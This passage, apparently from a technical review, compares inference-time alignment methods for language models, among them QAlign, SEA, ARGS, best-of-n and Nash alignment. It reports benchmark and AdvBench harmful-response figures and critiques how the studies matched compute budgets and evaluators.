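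β = σ / (√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)))

For σ = 1, this gives 0.52 at n = 32 and 0.32 at n = 1,024. Drawing more samples therefore acts like lowering β, which gives the reward more weight in best-of-n. QAlign keeps β at the user's setting, and extra steps bring it closer to the same target. The match between n and β is approximate because it equates the most common reward of the two distributions but not their spread.

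In the broader of their two experiments, the 8-billion-parameter TÜLU 3 model answered questions from five benchmarks, with 1,024 responses per question:

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6% | 74.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| Majority vote, no reward | 49.4% | 86.3% | 43.7% | 59.4% | 72.6% |
| Reward-weighted vote | 53.0% | 85.2% | 46.1% | 62.2% | 49.5% |
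| QAlign | 58.0% | 87.8% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| Majority vote, DPO model | 55.8% | 87.9% | 45.4% | 62.7% | 76.2% |

QAlign beats best-of-n by a wide margin, but n = 1,024 is an unfair setting for best-of-n. In Faria and Smith's curves, best-of-n's error rate falls and then rises as n grows, and with this general-purpose reward model it starts rising early. Best-of-n with a tuned n would have done better than the figures in the table.

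Majority voting is a stronger baseline because it uses no reward model and doesn't deteriorate in the same way. On IFEval, where responses are open-ended, minimum Bayes risk reranking by word overlap takes the place of the vote. It scored 72.6%, so the reward model and the chain together added 2.8 points. Weighting the same kind of samples by reward cut the score to 49.5%. IFEval is the closest of the five benchmarks to ordinary writing, but it only checks whether a response followed its instructions, so it can't show which response a reader would prefer.

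QAlign's lead over the DPO model comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA and MATH-500. On the other three benchmarks, the DPO model is ahead by less than a point. These results give no reason to choose QAlign over DPO training for instruction following.

In the narrower experiment, Faria and Smith trained a reward model for school mathematics and used it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On GSM8K, best-of-n outperformed QAlign over part of the budget range, before best-of-n's error rate began to rise. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses, QAlign matched majority voting only with a large budget. The reward model had fitted the original problems too closely, which harmed QAlign's results less than those of best-of-n or weighted voting.

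Faria and Smith compare methods over a range of FLOP budgets, which is the right way to test a claim about efficient use of compute. QAlign generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent samples, because each step rewrites, on average, the second half of a response. But the steps have to run in order, so with 500-token responses, a chain of 1,024 steps generates about 256,000 tokens in sequence, compared with 500 for best-of-1,024 run in parallel. QAlign might therefore suit work that can run overnight, but not chat replies.

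### Searching by gradient

Yuan and colleagues' method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), uses gradients to adjust a whole response at once. The "energy" is a single number for the whole response that determines how probable that response should be. Unlike block-level search, SEA can change the opening after it has written the ending.

They tested it mainly on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A separate classifier counted harmful responses:

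| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 66.0% | 50.8% | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Best-of-64 | 43.9% | 28.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| ARGS (token-level guidance) | 26.0% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Block-level beam search | 24.8% | 23.7% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| SEA | 5.6% | 6.9% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

SEA's advantage is very large for the weakest models and nearly disappears for the Instruct model, where SEA gave one harmful response and best-of-64 gave four. The margins are smaller on tasks that don't involve refusing. SEA correctly answered 58% of 200 sampled GSM8K problems, and best-of-64 answered 57%. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, SEA led the best alternative by zero to four points, which is well within chance.

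An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows that much of the safety gain doesn't depend on reward gradients. With a single starting response from the 1B model, SEA cut the harmful rate from 66% to 14%. Without reward guidance, the rate still fell to 31%, so about two-thirds of the improvement remained. Yuan and colleagues think the random changes explore more of the possible responses. Some harmful text may instead have lost its meaning, which would lower the harmful rate without producing a response anyone wanted. A pairwise comparison by readers would show which explanation is right.

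The best-of-N baseline also looks weak on MATH, a set of competition problems, where best-of-8 had an average reward of 4.84 and the single response averaged 6.19. Except by chance in a small test, the highest-scoring of eight samples can't average less than one sample drawn the same way. So the single response probably came from a different setting, such as greedy decoding or a lower temperature. Best-of-64 got 16% of the problems right, compared with 27.5% for the single response and 32% for SEA. Best-of-N might have beaten SEA if its candidates had been as good as the single response.

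The earlier search methods did even worse. Block-level beam search solved 0.5% of the MATH problems and ARGS solved 7%, so using reward to steer generation can ruin answers that the model would have got right on its own. On TruthfulQA with the 8B model, 73% of ARGS's answers were truthful, compared with 62% for a single response, but only 87% were informative, compared with 100%.

For budgets, Yuan and colleagues measured time and memory, using the 8B model on two large GPUs:

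| Method | Seconds per response | Memory per GPU | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 7.3 | 27.7 GB | 8.85% |
| Best-of-128 | 11.3 | 35.2 GB | 7.11% |
| ARGS | 63.3 | 62.8 GB | 8.27% |
| SEA, one start, 10 steps | 4.7 | 34.2 GB | 6.73% |
| SEA, four starts, 10 steps | 5.8 | 48.1 GB | 4.04% |
| SEA, four starts, 50 steps | 9.2 | 48.1 GB | 3.85% |

SEA did better than best-of-64 in less time, though it took more memory. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 prevented only one more harmful response in 520. ARGS was by far the slowest because it calls a reward model at every token.

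Other energy-based methods can be much slower than SEA. On subjective tasks with Llama 3 8B, energy-based decoding took 540 seconds, compared with 15 for direct decoding. Its software was unoptimised, so a faster version may be possible, but even with a tenfold speedup it would take 3.6 times as long as direct decoding.

### When preferences run in a circle

All the methods above maximize or sample from a single reward score, which can't represent the circular preferences among notes A, B and C (A over B, B over C, C over A). Inference-time Nash alignment instead uses pairwise preferences and is used to find a way of choosing responses, possibly at random, that no alternative would beat more than half the time. For the three notes, that means returning each a third of the time. This mixture wins exactly 50% of the time against any one of the notes.

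A fixed opponent is an especially poor test of a method that mixes responses. A rival that always returns A would win two-thirds of its comparisons against an opponent that always returns B, while the mixture would win only half. But unlike the mixture, the rival would lose to a method that always returns C. The evaluation has to include several strong opponents and report the worst result as well as the average.

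### The studies side by side

None of the four main studies combined a matched budget with human raters, as the table shows:

| Study | Same scorer for best-of-N? | Independent evaluator? | Matched budget? | Intervals for the main results? | Human raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO (Li and colleagues) | Yes | GPT-4 against best-of-N; on HH-RLHF rewards, usually the scorer itself | No, 15 samples against 30 or 60, with critiques uncounted | No | No |
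| AdaSearch (Quamar and colleagues) | Yes | GPT-4.1, told to judge one quality per task | Generated tokens, but not scoring | No | No |
| QAlign (Faria and Smith) | Yes | Automatic checks of answers and instructions | Yes, FLOPs over a range of budgets | No | No |
| SEA (Yuan and colleagues) | Yes | Classifiers for harm and truthfulness, and answer checks | Time and memory, on one model | No, only a spread for running times | No |
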